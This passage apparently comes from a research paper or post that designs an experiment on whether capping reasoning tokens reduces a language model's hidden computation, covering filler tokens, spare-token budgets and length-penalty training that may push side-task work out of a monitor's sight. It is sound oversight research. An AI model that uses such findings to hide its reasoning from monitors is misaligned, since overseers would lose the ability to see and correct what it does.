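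The results would count against a cap if *h* stayed flat, or fell only when visible accuracy also fell. A rise in *h* would be worse, because it would mean that the cap had reduced what the monitor could see by more than it had reduced what the model could do. If *h* fell only when the cap left fewer than 200 spare tokens, the cap would work in principle but be too tight for a mixed set of real tasks.

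A flat result from a single model wouldn't settle the question, because some models may not benefit from slack. Qwen3-235B, for example, gained nothing from counting before its answers when Baherwani and colleagues gave it solved examples. Researchers should include at least one model that is known to gain from filler. They should also repeat the experiment on a version trained with a length penalty, because such training may teach the model to do more of the side task in each forward pass.
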